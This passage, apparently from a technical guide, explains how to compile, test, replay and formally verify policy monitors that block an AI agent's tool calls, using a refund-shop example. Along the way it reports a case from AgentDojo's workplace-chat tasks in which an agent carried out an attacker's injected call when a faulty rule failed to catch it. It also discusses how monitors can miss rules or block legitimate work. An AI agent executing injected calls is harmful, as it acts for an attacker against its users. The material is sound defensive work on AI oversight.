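The two types of rule behave differently when a fact is missing. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call only while its condition is known to hold, so the call goes through if the monitor lacks the data to check it. "Precondition" rules are fail-closed: they block a call until their condition is known to hold, so missing or malformed data leads to a refusal. They are therefore the preferred type in NOMOS for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

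The model's answers vary from run to run, so EXTRACT runs five times and the compiler keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. This removes unstable readings, but not a misreading that the model repeats every time.

### Rules that could never work

Yu and colleagues found that, even with such a restricted vocabulary, 29 of the 79 candidate rules extracted for the airline policy (37 per cent) and 7 of the 53 for retail (13 per cent) had structural defects. The defective rules named real tools but could not have worked as intended.

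The clearest example comes from the retail policy, which tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups, by email and by name and postcode, that perform the authentication. The agent could therefore never have authenticated anyone, and every conversation would have failed. RESOLVE repairs such a rule by exempting the two lookups and leaving the other tools blocked until the user is authenticated.

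Other defects were less dramatic:

- Five airline candidates demanded the customer's confirmation for read-only tools, so that even checking a flight's status would have needed approval.
- Eight airline candidates and one retail candidate relied on an argument that the guarded tool does not have.
- Five airline candidates had a condition that no tool in the airline domain could ever satisfy.
- Eleven airline and two retail candidates applied to all tools, and the compiler had no way to narrow them down.

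After the repairs and rejections, the compiler merged duplicates and dropped the candidates that had lost the vote. Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

To test the effect of RESOLVE's checks, Yu and colleagues extracted a new set of candidates and compiled them with the checks off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. Using a stronger model for the extraction did not solve the problem. Six of its 91 candidates relied on arguments that their tools lacked, and one of its finished rules required authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the airline domain has no authentication tool. That rule would have blocked every call, but a second check removed it when the monitor loaded the rules.

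Users can notice defects of this kind because the agent stops working. A "forbidden" rule with the wrong argument is easier to miss, because its condition is never true and so it never blocks anything. This happened when Yu and colleagues compiled rules for AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. Without a check for this defect, the agent carried out the attacker's call in 15 of 105 cases. An automatic repair replaced the faulty condition with a broader one, and the number fell to zero. But the broader condition also blocked much of the legitimate work, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

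### What the structural checks cannot see

RESOLVE's checks take only milliseconds, but they compare names of tools and arguments and do not touch the meaning of a clause.

One airline clause reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". NOMOS turned it into a rule that blocks the tool for updating a reservation's flights whenever the booking is in basic economy. The tool exists and takes the right argument, so the rule passed every check. But the same tool also handles cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy allows even in basic economy. Yu and colleagues found four false refusals of this kind in the sample they examined. Their hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two rule sets would not have revealed it.

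The compiler can also miss clauses entirely. It produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. One retail clause that never became a rule limits where refunds may go, much like the shop's own Rule B. That clause and another missing one, about exchanging an item for itself, account for 21 of the 40 retail violations that the finished monitor let through. Another 13 occurred because the confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address.

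RESOLVE can also miss deadlocks between rules. It checks one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass even though each blocks the tool the other requires. Replaying the rules on recorded runs can expose unwarranted refusals before deployment, but it can't expose a missing rule, because a missing rule causes no refusals.

### Code, data rules or Cedar

The developers also have to choose a form for the policy. VeriGuard uses general Python code, which can express any rule that a program can check. A cap that depends on the customer's past orders, the product and the season is no harder to write than Rule A. However, code can be wrong in arbitrary ways, so it needs a verifier, and a manager who does not program cannot read it.

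With data rules in the style of NOMOS, Rule A would be a single record:

`precondition | tool: refund | condition: within_daily_cap`

A manager can read this, and a simple program can check it for structural defects. But somebody still has to write the code behind `within_daily_cap` and decide how it handles time zones and failed refunds. Writing rules as data helps when a long document repeats the same few conditions. For a single rule with its own arithmetic, most of the work is still in writing the code.

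Some data rules contain more structure. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant whose rules each have five parts: a tool that reads the car's state, a field name, a comparison, a threshold and an action. When the air conditioning goes on, for example, one rule closes every window that is more than 20 per cent open. A comparison like this needs no new vocabulary entry. However, the assistant compiles its rules at the first turn of a conversation, so nobody has time to review them.

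Cedar lies between code and data. It is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing authorisation rules, and both of the shop's rules fit into one statement:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.refunded_today + context.amount <= 100 &&
  context.destination == context.original_method
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` statement matches, so it refuses calls to a tool that the policy's author forgot. Writing a separate `permit` for each rule would be a serious mistake, because Cedar allows a request if any `permit` matches and no `forbid` does. A refund within the daily cap could then go to any card. Cedar's restricted syntax also lets analysis tools find contradictory rules and rules that have no effect.

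Cedar keeps no memory between requests, so other software has to calculate the day's total and pass it in. Much of the logic for a rule that depends on history therefore sits outside Cedar, where Cedar's tools cannot examine it.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares one policy written in three forms, as logic rules, as ordinary code with risk scores, and as instructions for a language model. Given the same structured facts, all three versions judged the same 20 scenarios correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially without the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that the forms are equally reliable, and a language model can be manipulated in ways that fixed rules cannot. Still, the result suggests that developers should worry more about missing rules than about the choice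 of language. The refund shop could use either Python or Cedar. Cedar is easier to review, but Python is the better choice if the shop expects to need rules that Cedar cannot express.

### How well language models translate rules

Part of the difficulty is the formal language itself. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) built 5,800 access-control scenarios across 44 domains, each with a verified Cedar policy as the correct answer. They report that even leading models often write policies that permit or refuse the wrong requests. Models without special training rarely produced valid Cedar, but when they did, the logic was often right. Training on verified examples therefore helped mainly by teaching the models to express in Cedar the reasoning they could already do.

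Judging such translations requires a correct answer to compare them with, and existing collections of written requirements do not include one. *AutoCedar* (2026) therefore starts each of its 200 reference cases from a formal specification. A program compiles the specification into Cedar, and a language model rewrites it as an organisation's written requirement, so each text has a correct translation. The texts are probably also clearer than real policies, whose writers did not start from a formal specification.

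In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock use a loop to translate an agent's written policy into Cedar rules. A language model writes the rules, two critics examine them, and the loop repeats until the rules are good enough. The "hard" critic uses Cedar's own tools to look for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic, consisting of two more language model calls, judges whether the rules match the original text.

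Mondl and colleagues tested their loop on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had written a policy of 88 rules for this benchmark and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues ran the whole policy through their loop, added checks copied from Hong and colleagues' software, and replayed recorded runs through the result. They conclude that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-programmed ones.

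The study's evidence for this is that the Cedar rules blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the test condition. But the block rate can be high even if the Cedar rules cover little of the written policy. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both refuse any change unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. They block the first change attempted by an agent that never asks for confirmation, even if the loop has translated no other rules. The study did not measure how many legitimate tasks the agent could still complete.

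Each published rule is labeled with its source, which allows a more direct count. Nineteen rules come from the written policy and cover 17 of its numbered clauses, and another 20 come from the copied checks. One numbered clause may contain several of the 88 rules, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 23, but they do not support the claim of substantially greater coverage. The study does show that a model can produce a working set of Cedar rules from a long document, including rules about earlier steps.

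In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) evaluated model-generated rules more directly. Each rule in their language has a trigger, a check and a response. Before a bank transfer, for example, a rule might check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to approve. They had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a description of the agent, three sample rules and, in most tests, examples of risky behaviour. For a household robot, 95.56 per cent of the generated rules' interventions were justified (precision), but the rules caught only 70.96 per cent of hazards (recall). Rules that people had written for the same kind of robot stopped every hazardous task in the test.

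The precision figure needs some caution, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere give the same 95.56 per cent as the share of risky scenarios in which the rules intervened, which would be recall. In their other tests, generated rules caught 87.26 per cent of risky code and prevented traffic violations in 5 of 8 driving scenarios. The model is now well out of date, and a current one would probably do better. But Yu and colleagues found the same pattern of precise rules with gaps between them in 2026, and Wang and colleagues intend users to review and approve generated rules.

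### Reviewing the policy clause by clause

A person therefore still has to compare the formal rules with the written ones. The best reviewer is someone who knows the business and did not take part in the translation. A programmer can explain the code to them.

The review should start from the written document, because a reviewer who starts from the formal rules won't notice a missing one. The reviewer should list every clause with either its rule or a note explaining why it has none and how the shop handles it instead. Yu and colleagues' missing refund clause would have stood out in such a list. A compiler that records the source sentence of each rule, as NOMOS does, makes this comparison much quicker.

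For each rule, the reviewer then needs to see which tools it guards, which reading of the clause it uses, and where its facts come from. The source of the facts is easy to overlook. For example, one of Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules blocks a prescription until the user has confirmed an allergy check. The rule is exact, but software outside Cedar decides whether the user has confirmed by searching earlier messages for words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none", and that search can be wrong.

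The reviewer should also check what happens when a fact is missing. Mondl and colleagues have two rules that require the same confirmation before a change to a record. If the session data are missing, one rule blocks the call and the other does nothing. The stricter rule then protects the records, but deleting it later as a duplicate would remove that protection.

Even if each rule is correct, someone needs to read them together. In the same set, one rule forbids urgent priority for a medical order unless the user has asked for it. Another, copied from the benchmark's software, forbids any priority except "stat", the most urgent one. Together, they allow a routine order only if it states no priority. Cedar's tools would not report a contradiction, because the rules still allow some orders, but a nurse who read both rules would see the problem.

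Concrete cases help people who don't read formulas to check the specification. For Rule A, the manager can look at a customer who has already received 60 euros and confirm that the policy should allow 40 more and refuse 41. For Rule B, the programmer might ask for an example of an order and its original payment method. If the manager picks an order that the customer paid for partly with a gift card and partly with a credit card, the specification doesn't cover it, because it assumes a single payment method for each order. The shop then has to decide how to divide such a refund, and the policy needs data on how much the customer paid with each method.

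## Testing the policy in simulation and on recorded runs

The review exposed the gap in Rule B only because the manager happened to pick an order with two payment methods. Testing is a more systematic way to look for such gaps. It is necessary even when a proof will follow, because a proof only shows that the policy meets the specification, and the specification may be wrong about the world.

Suppose the shop's refund tool adds the delivery charge to whatever amount the agent requests. The policy correctly allows a refund of 100 euros, but 105.90 euros leave the shop's account. One trial run of the tool against a copy of the payment system would reveal this. In ToolGuardian, Ravindran and Deochake run each tool in a mock environment and compare its effects with its description. They do this to find malicious tools, but the same comparison can expose a badly documented one.

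A proved policy can also block legitimate work. The specification assumes one payment method per order, so the policy would block the gift-card share of a split refund. A test based on a real order would reveal this.

### Tests from the model that wrote the policy

VeriGuard tests its policy before trying to prove it correct. A language model writes the tests for PyTest, a standard Python testing tool, using the user's request, the requirements and assumptions from the validator, and the policy function itself. The model is told to cover ordinary inputs, boundary cases such as zero and negative numbers, and inputs that should cause an error. If a test fails, the model receives the function and the error message, explains the bug, and returns a corrected function. The loop ends when every test passes or after a fixed number of rounds.

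Testing the policy can catch crashes and forgotten cases with little effort. For Rule A, a test with a refund of minus 500 euros would lead the model to add the missing condition that the amount must be positive. But the correction prompt in Miculicich and colleagues' paper is written on the assumption that the fault is in the function. If the test is wrong, the loop can change a correct policy to match it.

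The tests can also share the policy's misreading of a rule, as with the cap applied per order. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured a related problem in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They planted faults in 145 past code changes from three large Python projects, kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write new tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 per cent of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, while only 2.4 to 4.8 per cent revealed the fault.

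The model in that study was given only the old and new code, and it revised each test until the test passed or it ran out of attempts. VeriGuard's test writer is also given the request and the requirements, so it should do better, but the risk remains whenever a model infers what the code should do from the code itself.

### Two tests that miss a broken cap

Here is a refund policy with the opposite mistake to the one that forgot the day's total:

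```python
def policy(arguments: dict) -> tuple[bool, str]:
    if arguments["refunded_today"] < 100:
        return True, "Within the daily limit."
    return False, "Over the daily limit."
```

The function never uses the amount, so a customer who has already received 99 euros today could get another 5,000. Two plausible tests still pass. The function allows the refund when the total is 0 and the amount is 50, and refuses it when the total is 100 and the amount is 10.

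The proof would expose this mistake, but ordinary use might not. The function allows every refund that Rule A permits, so no honest customer has a reason to complain.

The two tests also achieve full coverage, meaning they run every line of the function, which shows how little coverage can mean. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that coverage is only weakly related to a test suite's ability to find faults once the suite's size is taken into account, and recommends mutation testing as a stronger criterion. Mutation testing involves planting small faults in a program and running the tests on each faulty version, or mutant (*Test vs Mutant*, 2026). The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

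The correct condition for Rule A is `amount > 0 and total + amount <= 100`. The two tests detect two of the following five mutants, a score of 40 per cent:

| Change to the correct policy | Do the two tests detect it? | A test that does |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the amount alone with 100 | Yes | Total 100, amount 10: refuse |
| Raise the limit to 1,000 | Yes | Total 100, amount 10: refuse |
| Check only that the total is below 100 | No | Total 60, amount 41: refuse |
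| Replace `<=` with `<` | No | Total 60, amount 40: allow |
| Drop `amount > 0` | No | Total 0, amount −500: refuse |

The manager had already confirmed the cases with 40 and 41 euros during the review, so they only need copying into the test suite.

Simple edits to the code may not produce the most revealing mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) therefore gives a language model the correct program and its tests and asks for a faulty version that still passes them. A larger test suite then confirms that the version is faulty. The broken cap is a mutant of this kind.

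All five tests would still pass if somebody deleted Rule B from the policy, because none of them involves a card. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, found that test suites for agents often have this gap. They created 1,084 mutants of ten workflows in which several agents share tools. The ordinary suites detected only 19 to 28 per cent of the mutants that removed a restriction, the lowest rate for any type of fault. This is plausible because an agent doing routine work seldom attempts a forbidden action, so removing the restriction usually changes nothing. For each rule, the shop needs at least one test that attempts what the rule forbids.

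### Replaying recorded runs

Recorded runs show what agents actually do, including cases nobody thought of when choosing test inputs by hand. Yu and colleagues use them to find rules that refuse legitimate work. They take transcripts of the agent working without a monitor and pass its calls through the policy in order, updating the history as the monitor would. This replay doesn't need a language model. For each pair of a rule and a tool, they count how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that ended successfully, and they flag the pair for repair if the share reaches 90 per cent.

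The clearest case comes from the telecom part of τ²-bench. Under the policy document, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. About half of all successful runs contained such a request, so the rule would have disrupted much of the agent's work.

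NOMOS had attached the same condition to the tool that resumes a customer's line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues concluded that the developer should detach the condition from the payment tool and keep it on the line-resuming tool. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a sound restriction on resuming lines.

This single example comes from the development case that led Yu and colleagues to add the replay, and they already knew of it when they set the threshold at 90 per cent. In the airline and retail domains, the replay flagged nothing, although the airline rule on basic economy wrongly blocked cabin upgrades. All 15 calls that this rule refused in the successful runs were attempts to change only the cabin. A developer who read the refused calls could have spotted the pattern, so the replay is more useful for finding calls to read than for the score it produces.

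Replaying runs recorded without the monitor cannot show how the agent would react to a refusal, because the recorded agent carries on as if its call had gone through. For example, the airline rules would have refused five of the six flight bookings in successful runs. Most such refusals occurred because the agent made a second change after a single "yes" from the customer. A live agent can ask the customer again and then proceed, and the agent completed more airline tasks with the monitor on than without it.

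A successful run can still contain calls that were not permitted. Of the 239 successful retail runs, 52 contained a violation, so some refusals in these runs are correct. The replay also provides no evidence about tools that no successful run used.

A shop that has never run an agent has no transcripts to test the policy on, but it probably has records of refunds made by its staff. Running the policy over last month's refunds would quickly reveal the orders with split payments.

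### Running the agent with simulated customers

Developers have to run the agent with the monitor in place to see how it reacts to a refusal. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable environment. The agent receives a policy document and tools that read and change a database of invented records. The retail database, for instance, holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about the customer's identity and goals. The two exchange messages while the agent calls its tools. At the end, a program typically checks the state of the database, so an agent that claims to have made a refund but hasn't will fail.

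For the telecom domain, Barres and colleagues build tasks from three kinds of function. An initialisation function creates a problem, for example by putting the customer's phone into airplane mode. A solution function fixes it, and an assertion function checks the result, such as whether the phone has service again. The simulated customer also has tools, and can switch airplane mode off when the agent asks. A program combines these functions into 2,285 tasks and verifies that each task is solved after all the solution steps and not before.

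The refund shop could build a scenario in the same way:

1. The initialisation creates a customer with a delivered order and 60 euros of refunds from earlier in the day.
2. The simulated customer asks for 40 euros back.
3. The assertion requires a total of 100 euros for the day, with the new refund on the original card.

In a second version, the customer asks for 41 euros and keeps insisting, and the total must stay at 60. Developers should run each scenario several times because the agent may behave differently each time. Barres and colleagues run every task four times and also report how often an agent succeeds in all four runs.

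A live test should count correct and incorrect refusals for each rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) did this for five hand-written checks on the airline tasks, comparing each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation check refused 161 calls, none of which appeared in the reference solution. The baggage check refused 42 calls, 40 of which did appear there. The main set of four checks included both and still raised overall task success, so that total alone would not have revealed the faulty baggage check.

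Live runs also reveal problems that replays cannot. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. In the retail domain, a bug in one check blocked the agent's corrected retries, which the tool itself would have accepted.

The benchmark evaluates a run by repeating its recorded calls in a fresh environment, which has no monitor. Reddy and colleagues had to remove the refused calls from the record first, because otherwise those calls would have run during the evaluation.

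### How far to trust a simulated customer

The simulated customer can cause a failure too. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample. They found customer errors in 47 per cent of airline conversations, 40 per cent of retail ones and 16 per cent of telecom ones. The errors made the task impossible in 13, 12 and 6 per cent of conversations. They attribute the lower telecom figures to the customer's tools, which leave less room for improvisation.

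*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of its simulated user's 312 responses were incorrect. This error rate is per response, and a conversation contains many responses, so it is not directly comparable with error rates per conversation.

Even a simulated customer that follows its instructions may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A refund policy that requires explicit confirmation will probably seem less obstructive in simulation than with real customers, some of whom respond to a clear question by complaining instead of answering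 it. The shop should have some people play the customer before a full launch.

### Scenarios from someone who has not seen the code

Someone who knows the written rules but has not seen the code should write a separate set of scenarios. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and others that repairs its generated code until it passes tests based on a language model's examples. A separate suite of 61 hand-written tests then scores the result. The separation matters because a test used to guide the repair is not independent evidence that the repair worked.

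Every forbidden scenario needs to be paired with a permitted one that differs as little as possible, because a policy that refuses everything would pass all the forbidden ones. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does this for retail tasks, pairing each of 96 tasks that the agent cannot properly complete with one that it can. All 96 went through independent review. The shop's earlier decisions about Rule A supply several pairs. For instance, the policy should refuse a customer who has received a refund of 60 euros and asks for 60 more, but it should allow the new refund if the bank has returned the earlier one.

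The expected answers also need checking. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the revised benchmark τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, yet the expected answer is to permit a workaround in one and to refuse in the other. No policy based on that clause alone could satisfy both. To fix this, the airline needs to decide what the clause means.

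### Deciding what to repair

A failed test does not always call for a change to the policy. The pattern of failures usually points to the part that needs work:

| What the developers see | Likely cause | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails, and the written rule clearly supports the test | A coding mistake | The policy function |
| A test fails, and the written rule can be read either way | An undecided question | The specification, once the manager has decided, and then the code and the tests |
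| A mutant passes every test | A gap in the test suite | The test suite; the policy may be correct |
| A rule refuses nearly every use of one tool in successful runs | A reversed condition or the wrong tool | That pairing of rule and tool, leaving the rule's other tools alone |
| A rule's mistaken refusals all have something in common | A rule broader than its clause | The rule's condition |
| A forbidden call runs | A missing rule, or one that does not cover the tool | The list of clauses and the tools attached to each |
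| The policy decides correctly on the facts it received, but the facts are wrong | A faulty lookup or calculation | The source of the facts |
| The agent repeats a refused call until the run ends | An unhelpful refusal message or poor planning | The message or the agent's instructions |
| The task fails without a refusal or a forbidden call | The agent, the simulated customer or the expected answer | Whichever the transcript shows to be at fault |

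After each repair, the developers should rerun the permitted scenarios as well as the forbidden ones, because a repair that stops attacks can also block ordinary work, as it did in NOMOS's workplace-chat test.

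## Proving that the policy code meets its contract

Tests cover a few dozen refunds, but the policy has to be right for every total and amount. A verifier can check all of these cases at once because it analyzes the code using symbols instead of running it on specific numbers. It needs only the policy function and its contract.

### What the verifier has to prove

Computer scientists write such a claim as a Hoare triple, {*P*} *c* {*Q*}, where *P* is the precondition, *c* is the code and *Q* is the postcondition. For Rule A, *P* can be "true", since the policy has to give the right answer for any input. *Q* could be "if the answer is 'allow', then *T* + *amount* ≤ 100".

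The triple can be read as a claim of either partial or total correctness. Kansas State University's *Termination* defines partial correctness to mean that if the precondition holds and the code finishes, the postcondition will hold. Total correctness also requires the code to finish. A function that always loops forever therefore meets every contract in the partial sense, because it never finishes with the postcondition false. If a refund policy did this, the monitor would never receive an answer.

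To prove that a loop finishes, a verifier needs a termination measure, an expression that gets smaller in each round and cannot fall below a fixed bound. For a loop over the recipients of an email, the measure can be the number of recipients still to check. Some verifiers don't check termination unless the programmer asks them to. Gobra, a verifier for Go, checks only partial correctness by default, according to the Viper Project's *Termination*.

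Miculicich and colleagues use the total reading for VeriGuard and write that execution is "guaranteed to terminate". But the prompt that prepares a policy for the verifier asks only for preconditions and postconditions, and Nagini treats termination as a separate property with its own annotations. A policy that contains only comparisons and if-statements, such as Rule A, terminates because nothing in it repeats, so the claim is true without a proof. For a policy with a loop, termination is unproven unless the contract includes the extra annotation.

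### From code to a formula

Here is the broken cap from the tests again, now with typed arguments and a contract in Nagini's notation:

```python
def policy(total: int, amount: int) -> bool:
    Ensures(Implies(Result(), total + amount <= 100))
    return total < 100
```

`Ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `Result()` stands for the function's return value. The contract therefore requires the new total to be at most 100 whenever the function allows a refund.

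The verifier turns the code and the contract into a verification condition, a formula that must be true for every input if the code is to meet its contract. In this case it only has to replace `Result()` with the expression that the function returns:

*T* < 100 → *T* + *amount* ≤ 100

The arrow means "implies". The verifier also substitutes any values the code assigns to variables. For an if-statement, it produces one formula for each branch, with the branch's condition on the left of the arrow.

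The verifier then passes the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can reason about arithmetic. To check whether the condition holds for every input, the verifier uses the solver to search for an input that breaks it, which here means two integers with *T* < 100 and *T* + *amount* > 100. One such pair is *T* = 90 and *amount* = 50. The function allows this refund because 90 is less than 100, and the customer ends the day with 140 euros in refunds.

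The corrected function returns `amount > 0 and total + amount <= 100`, and its verification condition is

(*amount* > 0 and *T* + *amount* ≤ 100) → *T* + *amount* ≤ 100.

The right-hand side is one of the two conditions on the left, so it is true whenever the left-hand side is. A counterexample would need a new total that is both at most 100 and more than 100. The solver finds that none exists, which proves the formula for all integers.

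For such a short policy, the proof shows little more than that the programmer copied the condition correctly. It becomes more useful once people edit the function. Suppose somebody adds a line at the top that allows any refund between 1 and 5 euros, to save the staff time. All five tests from the mutation table still pass, but the verifier now has to prove that 0 < *amount* ≤ 5 implies *T* + *amount* ≤ 100, which is false for a customer who has already received 100 euros. With that line, the agent could pay out 5 euros at a time without any daily limit.

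### What Nagini can and cannot reason about

VeriGuard runs ETH Zurich's *Nagini* as a black box. Nagini first checks the Python file with the type checker Mypy, then translates the function and its contract into Viper, a simpler language designed for verification. A Viper back-end produces the formulas for Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. Finally, Nagini maps any errors back to lines of the Python file. In *15 Years of Viper*, Müller counts over a dozen verifiers built on Viper, for languages including Go, Java and Rust.

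Viper has two back-ends. One generates verification conditions much like those above. The other, which Nagini uses by default, relies on symbolic execution. It follows each path with symbols in place of values and collects the conditions along the way. For the refund policy, both back-ends give the solver essentially the same question.

*Modular Specification and Verification of Security Properties for Mainstream Languages* (2022), a doctoral thesis, describes Nagini as covering "a substantial subset of Python 3". The subset includes classes, inheritance and threads, but excludes reflection (code that inspects or changes its own structure) and code generated at run time. Function parameters and return values need type annotations. By default, Nagini proves that a function raises no runtime errors or undeclared exceptions, so a proved policy should not crash on an unusual refund.

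VeriGuard's policies fit this subset awkwardly. They take a single argument of type `dict`, which doesn't specify for the type checker what kinds of value the dictionary holds. Dictionaries and lists also require permissions in the contract, because Viper tracks which memory locations a function may read or change. It is easier to have a few lines of ordinary code extract the values from the dictionary and pass them to a typed function like the one above. The proof doesn't cover those lines, so they should do nothing else.

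The shop can store amounts of money as whole cents, with a limit of 10,000, to avoid the difficulty of verifying decimal (floating-point) numbers in Nagini. By default, Nagini treats these numbers as abstract values, so "essentially nothing can be proved about them", according to ETH Zurich. One option treats them as exact real numbers, which ignores the rounding in the running program. Another models the rounding, but verification then usually takes very long or never finishes.

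Nagini's support for strings is less certain. *Viper*, by Müller, Schwerhoff and Summers, lists the built-in types as integers, booleans, references, sequences, sets and multisets, so a verifier for Python has to model strings with these. ETH Zurich's introduction to Nagini does not list the string operations that the tool can reason about. This matters for VeriGuard's example, the ban on emails to addresses outside the company, because the policy has to inspect the end of each address. Before relying on such a check, developers should try to prove it in a two-line function. If that fails, ordinary code can extract the domain and look up its number in a table, and the proved policy can compare numbers. The extraction code then needs its own thorough tests. Rule B is simpler because it only checks whether two payment methods are the same, so the shop can number the methods from the start.

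Verifying a loop requires an invariant, a statement that stays true from one iteration to the next. For a policy that allows an email only if every recipient is on an approved list, the invariant is "all recipients checked so far are approved". The verifier shows that this holds before the first iteration, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once all recipients have been checked. VeriGuard's prompt contains no instruction to write invariants, although the grammar and examples supplied with it may include some. Policies with loops are therefore likely to need extra rounds of repair or help from a person.

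Developers who find Nagini too demanding have few alternatives in Python. *VeriPy* (2026) presents a newer verifier that keeps its annotations in comments and leaves the function body unchanged. The verifier handles a narrower class of programs than Nagini, and the paper does not claim that it takes less proof effort.

### Proofs that succeed and do not help

The contract above restricts what the policy may allow but not what it may refuse, so a function consisting only of `return False` meets it. This function never allows a refund, so it never allows one that breaks the cap, and the proof succeeds immediately.

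A two-sided postcondition rules this out:

```python
Ensures(Result() == (amount > 0 and total + amount <= 100))
```

Now the function must allow exactly the refunds that Rule A permits. If the function were just `return False`, the solver would find a counterexample such as *T* = 0 and *amount* = 50, a refund that the policy should have allowed. VeriGuard's English constraints cover both allowed and refused refunds, but if the translation into Nagini's notation omits the part about allowed refunds, the proof still succeeds.

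A policy that refuses too much can also weaken security. Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that developers may switch off the protection altogether when policies are too narrow.

Preconditions can make a proof worthless in a less obvious way. Rule A says that the new total must not exceed 100, and a language model might write that "must" as a precondition:

```python
Requires(total + amount <= 100)
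```

The verifier now considers only refunds within the cap, so even `return True` meets the one-sided contract. Nagini removes the contract before the program runs, so nothing checks the precondition at run time, and the policy would allow a refund of 5,000 euros. A policy's preconditions should therefore contain only facts that other software guarantees, such as that the amount is a whole number of cents. The rule's conditions belong in the postcondition.

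Preconditions can also contradict each other. Suppose one programmer, working in cents, writes `Requires(amount >= 500)` to set a minimum refund of 5 euros, and another, working in euros, writes `Requires(amount <= 100)` to set a maximum of 100 euros. No number satisfies both, so the contract places no requirement on any refund and every policy meets it.

| Contract | A policy that refuses everything | A policy that allows everything | The correct policy |
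|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only if the new total is at most 100 | Proof succeeds | Proof fails | Proof succeeds |
| Allow exactly when the amount is positive and the new total is at most 100 | Proof fails | Proof fails | Proof succeeds |
| Allow only if the new total is at most 100, with that same condition as a precondition | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |
| Any postcondition, with contradictory preconditions | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds | Proof succeeds |

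Developers can detect several of these mistakes automatically. They can check for contradictory preconditions by temporarily adding the postcondition `Ensures(False)`, which no function that finishes can meet. If the verifier accepts it, either the preconditions exclude every input or the function never finishes. Developers can also replace the function body with `return False`, then with `return True`, and run the verifier on each version. Both proofs should fail if the rule permits some calls and forbids others.

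None of these checks would reveal a cap applied per order instead of per customer. Suppose the shop's contract is

```python
Ensures(Result() == (amount > 0 and order_total + amount <= 100))
```

and the code matches it. The contract is two-sided, has no preconditions and allows some refunds while refusing others. The proof is correct as well.

Renaming `order_total` to `total` would not help, because the verifier treats either name as an arbitrary integer. Even if the contract and code are right, the shop would enforce the wrong cap if the database query behind `total` added up refunds per order instead of per customer. The reviewer, who did not write the contract, can catch this by tracing each argument back to its query. A good exercise is to ask the reviewer whether the contract allows a customer who has already been refunded 60 euros on one order to get another 60 on a second. A reviewer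 who works through the query and the formula will notice if the first 60 euros are missing from the total.

### When the verifier rejects the policy

VeriGuard's language model has to repair the policy using Nagini's error message, which is typically that a postcondition "might not hold". This means only that Nagini found no proof, and the fault may lie in the code, the contract or Nagini itself.

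Miculicich and colleagues describe the feedback as a counterexample or an error trace. A counterexample is far more useful, since the values *T* = 90 and *amount* = 50 are almost enough to identify what is wrong with the broken cap. But ETH Zurich labels Nagini's counterexamples experimental, and users have to switch them on. Without them, the model has to work from an error message and a line number. Developers can also run CrossHair, which *VeriPy* describes as a tool that searches for violations of Python contracts.

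The broken cap is a fault in the code, but the contract can also be wrong. For example, the postcondition might use `< 100` even though the manager had decided that a refund may reach the cap exactly. The correct policy then fails at *T* = 60 and *amount* = 40, and somebody has to look up the manager's decision before changing anything.

Often a proof fails only because a contract is incomplete. For example, the policy might calculate the new total in a helper function that has no postcondition. Viper checks a call against the called function's contract and ignores its body, so the proof has no information about the returned total and fails even though the code is correct. ETH Zurich gives missing specifications as the likely reason when Nagini cannot prove trivial facts about a return value. Adding `Ensures(Result() == total + amount)` to the helper fixes the problem safely, because the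 verifier must prove the new postcondition too.

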